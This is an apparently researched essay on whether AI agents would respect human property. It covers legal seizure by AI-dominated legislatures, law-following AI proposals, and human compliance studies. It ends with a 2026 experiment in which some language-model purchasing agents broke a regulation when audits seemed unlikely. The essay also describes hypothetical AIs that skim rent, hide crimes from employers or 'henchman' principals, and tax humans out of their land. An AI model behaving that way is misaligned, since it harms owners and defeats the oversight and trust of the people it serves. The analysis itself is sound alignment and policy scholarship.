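Exact copying looks more useful for enforcers than for the population as a whole. Shulman suggests staffing a police force with copies of one trusted saved state, perhaps one copy per resident. Powers that didn't trust each other could form joint inspection teams, in which each side's copies could raise the alarm independently. A tax-funded force like this wouldn't shrink during the quiet generations or lose interest in its work. But it would have to keep learning as thieves improved, and each doubling of k doubles the enforcement needed. It would also be just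 as steadfast in a bad cause, and Shulman notes that the same copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime.

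## Would an agent that values law protect human owners if the law changed?

Birch would never steal a retired owner's rent, and it might spend its own capital to stop other AIs from doing so. But if a legislature makes it legal to take the owner's land, Birch's respect for the law gives it no reason to object and some reason to help. Suppose that Birches with 90 units of capital defend human titles against thieves with 10. If a new statute cancels those titles, the Birches will use their 90 units to help the bailiffs enforce it.

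Changing the law would also be safer for AIs than robbery. An AI that proposes a tax bill doesn't have to worry about informers, as conspirators do, and if the bill fails it can propose another one next year. F, the loss from a failed attempt in the seizure inequality, is therefore close to zero. A legislator that respects the law could vote either way on the bill, since both votes are legal. A parliament of Birches that wanted human land could tax the owners until they had to sell, without any member breaking a rule it cared about.

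### One tax and four loyalties

Whether a lawful agent would protect owners if the law changed depends on what it is loyal to. It might value the statutes now in force, the proper procedure for changing them, property rights as such, or the owners themselves. Loyalty to statutes or procedure is a kind of terminal lawfulness. Loyalty to property rights or owners is a different value, but it leads to much the same conduct while the law protects owners.

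Suppose the flats Birch manages bring in $50,000 a month, and a data centre on the same site would bring in $200,000 after construction costs. A legislature in which AIs hold most of the seats taxes all land at 80% of what it could earn in its most profitable use, or $160,000 a month for this site. An AI with a data centre there could pay the tax and keep $40,000. The owner of the flats is $110,000 short every month and can't afford to build, so has to sell. A buyer who wants a return of 5% a year will pay at most $9.6 million for the site, which would have been worth $48 million without the tax. The statute doesn't mention humans and the owner signs the contract of sale, so the sale is legal.

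If Birch values the statutes in force, it pays the tax out of the rent, bills the owner for the rest, and hands over the keys after the sale. A week before the vote, it would have resisted anyone who tried to take $160,000 a month from the same owner.

If Birch values procedure, it first checks how the tax became law. It refuses to pay if the AIs won their majority with forged ballots, or if the legislature ignored a court that had struck the tax down. Otherwise it pays. Humans may therefore be able to protect their property by writing the procedure while they still control it. They could adopt a constitution under which no land tax passes without the consent of most human voters, and AIs that valued procedure would respect this veto even if they held every seat in the legislature. But the constitution must also protect the veto from repeal by an ordinary majority, or AIs could repeal it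 and then pass the tax. Even a demanding procedure may not be enough, as in Assadi's example of the 49 states that could amend the Constitution to take Alaska's property. Humans might also sell their veto, or let someone talk them out of it, and AIs that valued procedure would accept that too.

A manager that valued property rights as such would judge the statute itself, and might refuse to pay a tax that it regarded as confiscation. It would have to decide which taxes count as confiscation. If it refused every tax, it would withhold money from the courts and police that protect the owner. If it accepted a 1% tax but not an 80% tax, the legislature could look for the highest rate the manager would tolerate. Such a manager would also have defended slave owners against abolition. After a forced sale, it might protect the buyer's title as firmly as it had protected the seller's.

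A manager that cared about the owner might hide the owner's money from the tax collectors, even if the law forbade it. But caring about a person is different from caring about that person's property. The manager could decide that the owner would be just as happy in a smaller flat with a good pension, and help to sell the owner's current home. It might also do nothing to protect other owners.

### Could others play the same trick?

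In an online debate about AI and property rights, one participant imagined that AIs might be radical Georgists, who follow the nineteenth-century economist Henry George in wanting to tax the value of land. The participant's flat could hold several hundred server racks, so the tax on it might be far more than a human could pay. AIs might even tax atoms, including the carbon in human bodies, which earns nothing for an AI economy.

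An opponent replied that people could own index funds or gold, which should grow in value along with the economy, and pay the tax out of the gains. This works only if the tax rises slowly enough. Someone with $10 million in shares that grow by 10% a year can pay a tax that starts at $500,000 and rises by 3% a year forever. If the tax rises by 8% a year, the money runs out after about 28 years. If AIs control the legislature, they decide how fast the tax rises, and they could tax the shares as well.

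The first participant's deeper worry was that a world of 8 billion humans who do no work and 8 trillion AIs who do all of it seemed unlikely to keep its present rules. If each had one vote, humans would have about 0.1% of the votes, and AIs would serve their own values better by setting taxes high enough to drive humans to extinction. The opponent answered that others could then do the same to those AIs. Groups don't always do what would bring them more resources, and people have left groups like the Amish alone. On this view, secure property is an equilibrium when nobody knows who will hold power next, provided that agents either dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation.

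The first participant asked how much risk aversion this required and how large the gains had to be. Several things stop young people from voting to kill the retired and share out their property. The participant thought that only one of these, the difficulty of organising, might restrain AIs, and that clever AIs would soon overcome it. Assadi would presumably answer that AIs can expect to retire too.

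The reply about playing the same trick appeals again to the precedent effect, which is in one respect stronger for taxes than for robbery. A general tax on badly used land would hit an obsolete AI as hard as a human, so AIs that expected to fall behind would have reason to vote against it. But a legislature could exempt land that AIs own, and an ageing AI would then have much less to fear. The precedent effect would then depend on whether owners outside the targeted group took such a vote as a sign that they would be next.

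### How Parliament took the monasteries

England's Parliament held such a vote in 1536. The country's nearly 900 religious houses, home to about 12,000 monks, nuns, canons and friars, then owned perhaps a quarter of the land. Kings and landowners had given them much of it over several centuries, often in return for prayers, and the houses' legal titles were as good as anyone's.

Henry VIII made himself head of the English Church in 1534. The next year his officials valued the Church's income and collected reports of misconduct in the monasteries. In 1536 Parliament gave the Crown the property of religious houses with an income of less than £200 a year, though the king could exempt some. The Act's preamble accused the small houses of sin and praised the large ones for keeping religion in good order. Abbots of large houses sat in the House of Lords when it passed the Act.

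Soon afterwards, royal agents pressed the large houses to sign deeds of surrender, and in 1539 the Crown executed the abbots of Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester for treason. An Act of the same year confirmed the king's title to the houses that had surrendered and to any that did so later. The last house, Waltham Abbey, surrendered in March 1540. Most of the monks received pensions.

An official who valued the statutes in force could have helped dissolve the monasteries throughout. One who valued procedure might have objected to deeds that abbots signed under threat, but would have had less reason to object once Parliament ratified the results. Only an official who valued property rights for their own sake had a clear reason to refuse in 1536. One who cared about the monks might have been satisfied with their pensions.

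Other owners did become less secure, but mainly those whose property resembled the monks'. In the autumn of 1536, tens of thousands of people in the north joined a rebellion, the Pilgrimage of Grace, amid rumours that the government would take the silver from parish churches next. In 1547 Parliament took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, and a few years later the Crown did confiscate much of the parish silver.

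Ordinary landowners had less to fear. The Acts preserved many outsiders' rights, such as leases, and by the time Henry died in 1547 the Crown had sold or given away most of the monastic land, much of it to nobles, gentry and officials. Such people sat in Parliament, so many who might have worried about the precedent gained from it instead. When Mary I, a Catholic, brought England back under the Pope in 1554, the buyers kept their land.

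This weakens the hope that fear of precedent will protect human owners from a hostile legislature. Lay owners had little reason to fear a rule against monasteries, and AIs might have just as little reason to fear a rule against humans. The abbots of the large houses did have reason to fear such a rule, but they failed to stop the first Act. Their failure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the king had recently executed prominent opponents. AIs that could vote freely might be quicker to defend the group just below them.

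### Agents that refuse illegal acts

The most developed proposal for making AIs lawful is motivated by a different danger, that governments and companies could use AIs to break the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AIs should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. This follows agency law, under which employees have no duty to obey unlawful instructions.

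The alternative, which *Law-Following AI* calls an "AI henchman", weighs the penalties its employer would face and breaks the law when it expects to get away with it. It may still obey most laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. In effect, it is Ash working for somebody else. The paper gives several reasons to think that penalties would restrain a henchman less than they restrain people. It has no fear of prison for itself, it would not betray its employer for a lighter sentence, and it may be possible to erase its memory. It could also hide its crimes from its employer, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

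One example is a prisoner who needs daily medicine to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. If a human warden withholds the medicine as a punishment, the prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden does the same, the prisoner can't sue it, because the statute applies only to persons, and the state may be immune. An AI that calculated penalties would find none here, so O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to show that an AI follows the law before giving it this kind of power.

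They also expect many customers to want henchmen, since every legal constraint prevents something a user might want. This demand creates a selection pressure against lawful AIs, and most of the remedies they discuss are ways to reverse it. Courts could hold developers liable for what henchmen do, government AIs could refuse to deal with them, and chip makers could build chips that run only certified agents. These measures would help protect human owners against theft and fraud, the crimes that Ash would commit.

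O'Keefe and colleagues do not want AIs to obey every law. They give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, and they are unsure how many other laws to include. Avoiding murder matters far more than avoiding jaywalking. They would also let an AI take some legal risks, because it is often unclear what the law requires.

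When the law changes, the AI would look up the new statutes and court decisions. In a doubtful case it might predict what a court would decide, ignoring any chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. This creates a new danger that one judge with an unusual opinion could change the behaviour of every law-following AI at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

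They have less to offer against bad laws. They accept that law-following AIs could become tools of repression in an autocracy and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, but they leave both problems for further research. They argue that AIs should follow the law rather than a company's idea of ethics because new laws in a republic need broad agreement among the people's representatives. This is a good argument when the people represented are human. But if AIs dominated the legislature, broad agreement might include hardly any of the people who own the land, and a law-following tax collector would still collect the land tax.

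O'Keefe's earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, offers a possible answer by defining the laws an AI should follow as "some defined set of human-originating rules". Under that definition, a tax enacted by AIs would not count as law, and Birch could ignore it. But the definition only helps if people can tell which rules humans made and AIs keep accepting that only humans can make law.

### When AIs write the law they obey

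Both conditions could fail gradually. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed an ordinance about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the United Arab Emirates has announced plans to draft national laws with AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes how the use of AI could spread from drafting laws to interpreting and enforcing them. An AI that influences the rules governing its own conduct has an incentive to make them lenient. Relying on those rules to control the AI is then circular, because the AI helps determine what they are.

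Several of Kolt's other concerns apply to a procedure meant to protect owners. If the AI that drafts a land tax and the AI that reviews it in court are built on the same model, the review may miss the draft's mistakes. AIs might also change the rules faster than humans could read them, or write rules that no human could follow. They might detect and punish every minor breach, so that people who wanted to challenge a law faced penalties before a court could hear them. An owner could lose land for missing a filing deadline announced that morning, and an agent that valued procedure would object only if it regarded fair notice as part of the procedure.

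*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys *legal alignment*, the study of how to design AIs that act in accordance with legal rules and principles. Kolt and colleagues see it as an advantage that the target of alignment updates automatically whenever a legislature amends the law, because developers then don't need to guess in advance what society will want. For human owners, this also means that whoever controls the legislature can change what every law-abiding AI is willing to do to them.

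The survey considers a similar case, in which laws are unjust. Kolt and colleagues are confident that a well-aligned AI would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They are less sure about tax laws that mainly harm a minority too weak to challenge them democratically. An AI that chose which tax laws to obey could undermine the equal application of the law, which human owners also depend on.

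One proposed response is to align AIs with international human rights, even where domestic law violates them. This could help, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to own property and forbids depriving anyone of it arbitrarily. A statute that cancelled only humans' property titles would look arbitrary, but a general tax of 80% on the best use of land might not. Some sincere reformers have wanted to tax land even more heavily.

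Kolt and colleagues also suggest limiting AIs' role in lawmaking so that humans keep the power to make the important decisions. If humans kept control of the legislature and most AIs valued legal procedure for its own sake, humans could hold on to their property long after they had lost the strength to defend it. The human legislature would need lawful AIs to enforce its decisions, and those AIs would have no reason to side with humans if humans lost control of the legislature.

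These ideas are at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) compiles the discussions of more than forty scholars and is not meant to present a consensus.

### Leaving other people's backyards alone

An AI legislator would need a reason other than respect for the law to vote against the land tax. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, describes a value that could provide one. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips, and would take anyone's property, or the atoms in their body, to make more. Carlsmith argues that decent people, besides wanting different things from Clippy, give some weight to what others want simply because the others want it, and respect others' "boundaries", such as their bodies, homes and property.

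Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belonged to very slow aliens with different values. In that scenario, Fridman could kill them all while escaping, but a nice person wouldn't, even if the aliens had no way to retaliate.

Carlsmith accepts that tolerance is also good policy, since free societies waste less on conflict and attract talented people. But these benefits often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. Carlsmith thinks humans and AIs may well have comparable power at crucial stages of AI development, so bargaining could do a lot of good for a while. Once their power was no longer comparable, owners would need AIs that respected boundaries without getting anything in return.

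In another of Carlsmith's thought experiments, a group of people who love paperclips are kind, law-abiding and unusually productive. They gradually become more powerful than everyone else combined, without breaking any laws. Most of the universe's resources go into paperclips, but everyone else keeps a large and secure backyard. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of catastrophe from robbery and murder. For someone worried about whether humans keep their property, it is a rather good outcome. However, Carlsmith simply stipulates that the group keeps respecting other people's boundaries after it becomes dominant.

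Giving an owner's wishes some weight may not be enough to protect the owner. Suppose an AI counts each dollar the owner loses as a loss of ten cents of its own. It will still vote for the tax if it expects to gain more than a tenth of what the owner loses. The weight has to be large, or the AI has to treat the boundary as one it may not cross merely for profit.

The agent also has to agree with humans about where the boundaries are. Carlsmith admits he has no settled account of when something becomes someone's property, or when it is fair to tax the rich to help the poor. An AI that sincerely wanted to respect human property might conclude that humans never had a good claim to land they did nothing to create. Most people also allow exceptions to boundaries, for instance to rescue an abused child. To tempt Fridman into taking over the alien world, Yudkowsky supposed that the aliens had something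 like factory farming. Humans have factory farming too, so a kind AI might think it was entitled to take at least the farms.

Carlsmith does not claim that AIs would arrive at this ethic by themselves, so somebody would probably have to instil it. A minimal version, in which AIs respect property rights and pass laws democratically, could still end badly. Carlsmith gives the example of a world somewhat like *The Age of Em* in which all the sentient agents eventually die, lose their property or fall behind through entirely legal processes.

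## What people do when the penalty disappears

People have sometimes been in the position Ash was in when the auditor closed, where the law still applied but nobody enforced it. Their behaviour gives only a rough idea of how much human obedience is terminal, because someone who can't be fined may still worry about an angry neighbour or employer.

### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

Until late 2002, police in New York could ticket the cars of diplomats at the United Nations, but diplomatic immunity meant the city couldn't make anyone pay. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses the city's records to compare officials from 149 countries. About 1,700 diplomats worked at the missions when the records began in November 1997, and by the end of 2002 diplomats had run up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. The most common offence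 was stopping in a no-standing or loading zone, which typically meant blocking a driveway or a business entrance.

A purely self-interested driver would have parked illegally whenever it was convenient, and some diplomats apparently did. Kuwait's diplomats collected about 249 unpaid tickets each per year, and Egypt's 141, while those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had almost none. Countries that surveys rate as more corrupt generally had more tickets, and a move from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer. This pattern remained when Fisman and Miguel adjusted for national income, and it also appeared in tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, when few diplomats would have been working. Since the diplomats all did similar jobs in the same part of the city, their parking habits probably came from home.

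In October 2002 the city gained the power to take away the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and the number of unpaid tickets fell by over 98%. The fall is good evidence that people like Ash respond strongly to a penalty. But because it measures tickets rather than people, it doesn't show how many diplomats are like Ash, or that nearly all the diplomats' obedience was instrumental. Suppose 90 diplomats in 100 never park illegally, and the other ten collect 100 tickets each a year. If the threat of losing their plates reduces those ten to two tickets each, the total falls from 1,000 to 20, which is a 98% fall even though 90 of the 100 diplomats were law-abiding all along.

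Fear of punishment at home could explain some of the good behaviour. Fisman and Miguel looked for signs of this and found few. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, most about the general problem. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting did not leave sooner than others. A former city commissioner recalled that missions rarely, if ever, punished their staff for tickets. Fisman and Miguel accept that this evidence isn't conclusive.

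Fisman and Miguel also found that diplomats' violations rose by an average of 8.4% for each extra month they stayed in New York. The proportional rise was steepest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a much lower level, and almost all of their increase came before enforcement began. Perhaps they were cautious versions of Ash and needed time to believe that nobody would punish them, or perhaps they began with real scruples and lost some of them. In either case, good conduct in the first months without enforcement was a poor guide to later conduct.

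### A church tax that nobody checked

Counting lawful people rather than offences requires knowing what each person owed and paid. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) had both figures for a German tax, which they studied in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*.

Members of the Protestant church in part of Bavaria are legally required to pay a local tax of €5 to €100 a year, depending on their income. Each May the church writes to ask them to work out what they owe and transfer the money. The church has the right to compare their payments with income tax records, which would expose every evader, but it had never done so. Dwenger and colleagues made the comparison themselves and found that about 20% of members paid at least what they owed, while most of the rest paid nothing.

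The payers might have paid because they overestimated the chance of an audit. To test this, the researchers worked with the church to vary the letters it sent to almost 40,000 people. A letter saying there would be no audits had only a small effect on compliance, so few people can have been paying out of a mistaken fear of audits. Letters announcing audits with a probability of up to 50% made previous evaders pay considerably more but had no significant effect on people who had already been paying in full. The evaders therefore behaved like Ash and the payers like Birch, since a new auditor changes a manager's behavior only if the manager has been skimming.

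Dwenger and colleagues found a sharp cluster of payments at exactly the sum the law requires, which they attribute to a sense of duty to comply. Some of the payers may have cared about the church more than the law. But the church encourages members to overpay and treats the excess as a gift to the parish, so someone who only wants to support the parish has no special reason to give exactly the required sum.

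However, 20% may underestimate how many people would respect property without enforcement. Ignoring a letter takes no effort, so the records don't distinguish dishonest members from disorganised ones. Property owners mostly need strangers to leave their land and money alone, and laziness makes that more likely.

The researchers also tried to make people more willing to pay. Moral appeals and information about what other members paid generally had weak effects. Rewards, such as public recognition, led people who already paid in full to give more, but led evaders to pay even less. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that a reward makes a compulsory tax look voluntary. If so, rewards could strengthen some people's sense of duty while giving others an excuse to pay less.

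### Waiting at a red light for nothing

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested whether people would obey a rule that, unlike the church tax, served no purpose. Their experiments had 14,034 participants, most of them Americans working anonymously online. In the basic task, each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. Participants started with $1 and lost five cents every second. They were told that they would earn most by moving as fast as possible, but that the rule was to wait for the light to turn green, which took 12 seconds. Nobody punished those who went through on red, and nobody else lost anything as a result.

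Waiting used up more than half the money, yet 70% of participants waited. When the researchers first asked questions to check that participants understood how much money they would lose by waiting, 58% still waited. The result was much the same when a cross above a grey area replaced the traffic light, so it doesn't depend on driving habits.

Most of these people were not obeying unconditionally. Gächter and colleagues asked separate groups what they would do if various percentages of other participants obeyed the rule, or disapproved of breaking it. About 22–23% would wait whatever others did or thought, and about 30% would wait only if enough others obeyed or disapproved. The unconditional share is close to the 20% who paid their church tax, but this may be a coincidence, because the studies measured different things in different populations.

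The conditional group resembles the conformists in Odouard and colleagues' model, who obey for as long as most of their group does, so violations can spread among them. In another experiment, participants who repeated the task alone waited 77% of the time, while those who first saw six others jump the light waited 55%. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker lowered obedience by about eight percentage points, whereas watching everyone obey hardly raised it. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following*, also found that seeing violations triggers more of them. Still, more than half the participants waited after everyone they had watched broke the rule.

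### When there is more to steal

Obeying the rules cost people little in all of these cases. Nearly every parking ticket was for $55, the church tax was at most €100, and waiting for the light cost about 60 cents. On Becker's account, a larger gain should tempt more people to break the rules, including those who value lawfulness for its own sake, but only weakly.

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested this with lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Research assistants handed 17,303 wallets to employees at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations, said they had found them in the street, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and three business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45. Employees contacted the owner about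 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries.

In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets containing $94.15. They then asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading economists to predict the results for the United States.

| Money in wallet | Reported (three countries) | Public's prediction (US) | Economists' prediction (US) |
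|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Security cameras, onlookers and differences between American states' lost-property laws didn't meaningfully change the effect of money. Nor does it appear that employees kept the cash and returned the rest, since more than 98% of the money was still in the wallets the researchers collected. Sympathy for the owner explains part of the pattern. A key is valuable only to its owner, and people were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues conclude that the discomfort of seeing oneself as a thief can grow faster than the temptation to keep the money.

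This is probably the most encouraging result for human owners. In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, a norm has a fixed value, so a large enough gain can outweigh it for anyone who puts some weight on money. The wallet results suggest that the norm's value can grow with the prize. If stealing any sum feels as bad to someone as losing 1.2 times that sum, no prize is large enough to tempt them. For someone else, the bad feeling might grow at the same rate but stop growing once it is equivalent to losing $10,000. That person would return $94 and keep $1 million. An experiment with less than $100 can't distinguish between these two people.

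The setting also favoured honesty. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost Wallet, Found Honesty* suggests that employees may have followed the example of the person who handed in the wallet, who had apparently just passed up the chance to keep it. Dealing with lost property may also have been part of their job. Even so, 28% did not report the wallets with the most money. Some may have been thieves, but others probably just didn't bother, since more than half the wallets without money went unreported too.

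### Fear and legitimacy

The best-known rival to the deterrence account comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) drew on interviews with Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and illegal parking. Tyler argued that people obey largely because they consider the authorities legitimate, meaning entitled to obedience, and much less because they fear punishment. He also argued that people judge legitimacy mainly by whether the authorities follow fair procedures.

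Some people in all of these studies obeyed even without a penalty, so deterrence can't be the only reason for obedience. But it explains fairly well how people react to new penalties. The diplomats stopped getting tickets, and the church's evaders paid when they expected audits. Gächter and colleagues ran a version of the traffic light task in which going through on red also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and 61% of participants waited, compared with 55% without the donation. A 10% chance of losing all their earnings, which was too low to make waiting profitable, left the rate practically unchanged, while a 90% chance raised it to 78%. So people differ in whether they need a penalty, and those who need one seem to respond roughly as Becker assumed.

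The evidence for Tyler's view is less direct. Norwegian diplomats had no obvious reason to consider New York's parking rules more legitimate than Kuwaiti diplomats did. But goodwill towards the host country may have mattered. With other differences held constant, missions from countries that received American economic aid had about half as many tickets as those from other countries.

Obedience to the traffic light is even harder to explain by legitimacy, because the only authority behind the rule was an experimenter who had written it on a screen. Lucas Molleman, one of the researchers, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025) that people act partly out of a "sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules". That may well be true, but the experiments measured whether obedience depended on other people's conduct and opinions, on harm and on penalties,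 so participants who waited unconditionally might have thought the rule legitimate or might have been in the habit of doing as they were told.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had another explanation, which Hoeft et al. (2025) compare with the economic one. Raz thought that people may weigh all their reasons for acting, as economists suppose, when no legal norm applies, but that a law replaces this weighing, much as an internalised rule does. Hoeft et al. note that when little is at stake, legal norms simplify a decision rather than add considerations to it. That would fit the church members who paid exactly what they owed, but perhaps not people deciding about a fortune, who have more reason to think it over.

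It would matter to human owners which account is right, because a legal system can lose its legitimacy even while its courts can still enforce the law. Someone who obeys because they think the authorities are fair may stop once the authorities seem unfair. AIs with a similar disposition might feel little duty towards a legal system that let humans own everything and gave AIs no rights. This is another argument for Assadi's proposal to let AIs own property, and unlike Assadi's own argument, it doesn't require AIs to fear losing their property.

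### What competition does to honest firms

None of the people in these studies had a rival ready to take their job if they stayed honest. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition can spread unethical practices even among people who dislike them, without anyone becoming greedier. Shleifer treats ethical conduct as something people spend more on when they are richer. If one firm cuts its costs and prices by employing children, its rivals earn less, and their owners can no longer afford to be as ethical as before. Some start employing children too, and others go out of business.

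Corruption can spread in the same way. An importer who bribes a customs officer to charge a lower tariff can undercut one who pays in full, and neither party to the bribe has any reason to report it. In some countries, senior officials also sell posts that let the holder collect bribes. An honest applicant can't afford such a post, because only a corrupt official would earn back the price.

The same thing could happen to Birch. Suppose that managing a flat costs $90 a month, and that two firms each charge $100 for it. One uses Birch, and the other uses Ash, which skims $20 a month from the rent. Ash's firm can then lower its fee to $85 and still make $15. If owners can't detect the skimming, they will move to the cheaper firm. Birch's firm then has to match the fee and lose $5 a month on every flat, or replace Birch.

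Shleifer doubts that persuasion can do much against this pressure when firms have no profits to spare. Campaigners may be able to shame Nike out of employing children, because its famous name earns it more than it needs to survive, while a small subcontractor has no such surplus. Government regulation can help, but Shleifer expects that it will often fail to stop practices that cut costs.

Shleifer is optimistic about the long run, though. He argues that competition makes societies richer, and that richer people are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour and for enforcement. This seems a fair reading of the past two centuries, but it depends on income per person rising, which subsistence wages for ems would rule out. Such an economy could grow enormously without giving any worker more to spend on honesty. Only AIs that owned capital could afford to act ethically when doing so lost them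 money.

Other economists are less worried about competition. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, argue that intense competition doesn't crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions. But it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profit organisations. Birch obeys the law whatever the consequences, so it is unclear whether the first finding applies to it. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, shows that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct in some circumstances, for example if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response, which an AI might not have.

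Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design online experiments that compared moral behaviour with and without competition. They received 95 designs, randomly selected 45 to run, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to them. In one design, participants solved puzzles and received 10p for each one they reported solving. In the competitive version, they received a further 70p if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival, which gave them an extra reason to lie. In another design, participants positioned sliders on a screen, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25 players, and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

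Across all 45 designs, competition made people behave slightly worse. When the researchers analysed every design in the same way, the effect was a Cohen's d of −0.086 (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, this effect means that about 53% of people who weren't competing behaved better than the average competitor, compared with 50% if competition made no difference.

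The results also varied between designs by more than chance could explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly showed no clear evidence of an effect.

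These results do not refute Shleifer. The experiments were brief, and no participant could be driven out of business by a less scrupulous one. The experiments measured how competition changes a person's conduct in the short term, while Shleifer's argument is about which practices people can still afford after years of lower profits. Competition could drive honest firms out of business without changing anyone's character.

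### From people to AI workers

Ems would be copies of people, so the human evidence should apply to them most directly, but the share of lawful ems could differ from the share of lawful people. Suppose one person in five obeys the law unconditionally, and these people are as productive as everyone else. If copies of five people end up doing all the work in some trade, there is a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance that none of the five obeyed unconditionally.

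The evidence is weaker for AIs that developers train from scratch. People's guilt about stealing comes from their upbringing, and probably also from evolution in small groups, where a thief would meet the victim again and others would soon hear about the theft. The employee who returns a wallet to a stranger may be acting on feelings that evolved under those conditions. An AI might pick up similar attitudes from human writing, but it could also learn to describe guilt accurately without acting on it.

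Some of the findings depend less on human psychology. Any agent that obeys only for instrumental reasons should respond to audits as the Bavarian evaders did. Like the diplomats in New York, it may also need time to discover what it can get away with, although an AI that could share its discoveries with a million copies would presumably need much less. More encouragingly, diplomats with the same immunity behaved very differently depending on where they came from. If upbringing can make that much difference to people, training might do the same for AIs, and developers have far more control over training than parents have over a childhood.

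The stakes in these studies were small. At $55 a ticket, even Kuwait's diplomats each avoided only about $13,700 a year in basic fines. Nobody had the chance to take a house, let alone everything that a whole class of people owned.

The victims were also in a much better position than retired humans might be. New Yorkers could complain about blocked driveways, and their city eventually got the power to punish the drivers. The church could have started auditing its members at any time. The wallets' owners appeared to be local residents with ordinary names, much like the employees who returned their money. None of these experiments tested how people treat owners who can't resist and whom they regard as a different kind of being. The removal of the Cherokees is closer to that situation, and many of the settlers who took Cherokee land would presumably have returned a neighbour's wallet.

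## What tests of AI systems show about rule-following

Researchers can put an AI model, unlike a diplomat, in the same situation hundreds of times, change one sentence, and see whether it still obeys. They can therefore run at least a rough version of the test that separated Ash from Birch, in which they remove the penalty and observe what the model does.

### The price of a toner cartridge

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, each act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. Each model's standing instructions were to keep costs down. The instructions also included a note from the legal department that state rules now required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest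 uncertified one $2,800.

When the note didn't mention a penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. When Okamoto and colleagues added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still obeyed every time, but Gemma 4's compliance fell to 48% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 34%. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so differences of about ten points mean little.

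Becker's model explains only part of this. Obeying cost an extra $2,400, the same as the smaller fine, so breaking the law saved money on average unless an audit was certain. But breaking the law would have saved even more when there was no fine, and yet the models obeyed. Okamoto and colleagues think a fine turns a prohibition into a price. They cite a study of daycare centres where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

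Gemini may also have been weighing the expected penalty from the start. A model given no information about the penalty may assume that breaking state law is expensive, so learning that an audit is unlikely and the fine is modest would lower the penalty it expects. The experiment's four levels of enforcement didn't include one in which the model learned that there was no penalty, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

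The models that obeyed regardless of the fine are closer to Tyler's view that people obey authorities they consider legitimate. However, developers train models to follow their standing instructions, which here included the regulation. A model's choice of toner therefore doesn't show whether it respected the law or whoever wrote the instructions.

A third theory, expressive law, holds that laws work partly by signalling what other people find acceptable. The researchers tested this by telling models what had happened to others. When the models learned that another company had been fined, compliance rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. But news of a fine also makes punishment look more likely, so deterrence could also explain the increase.

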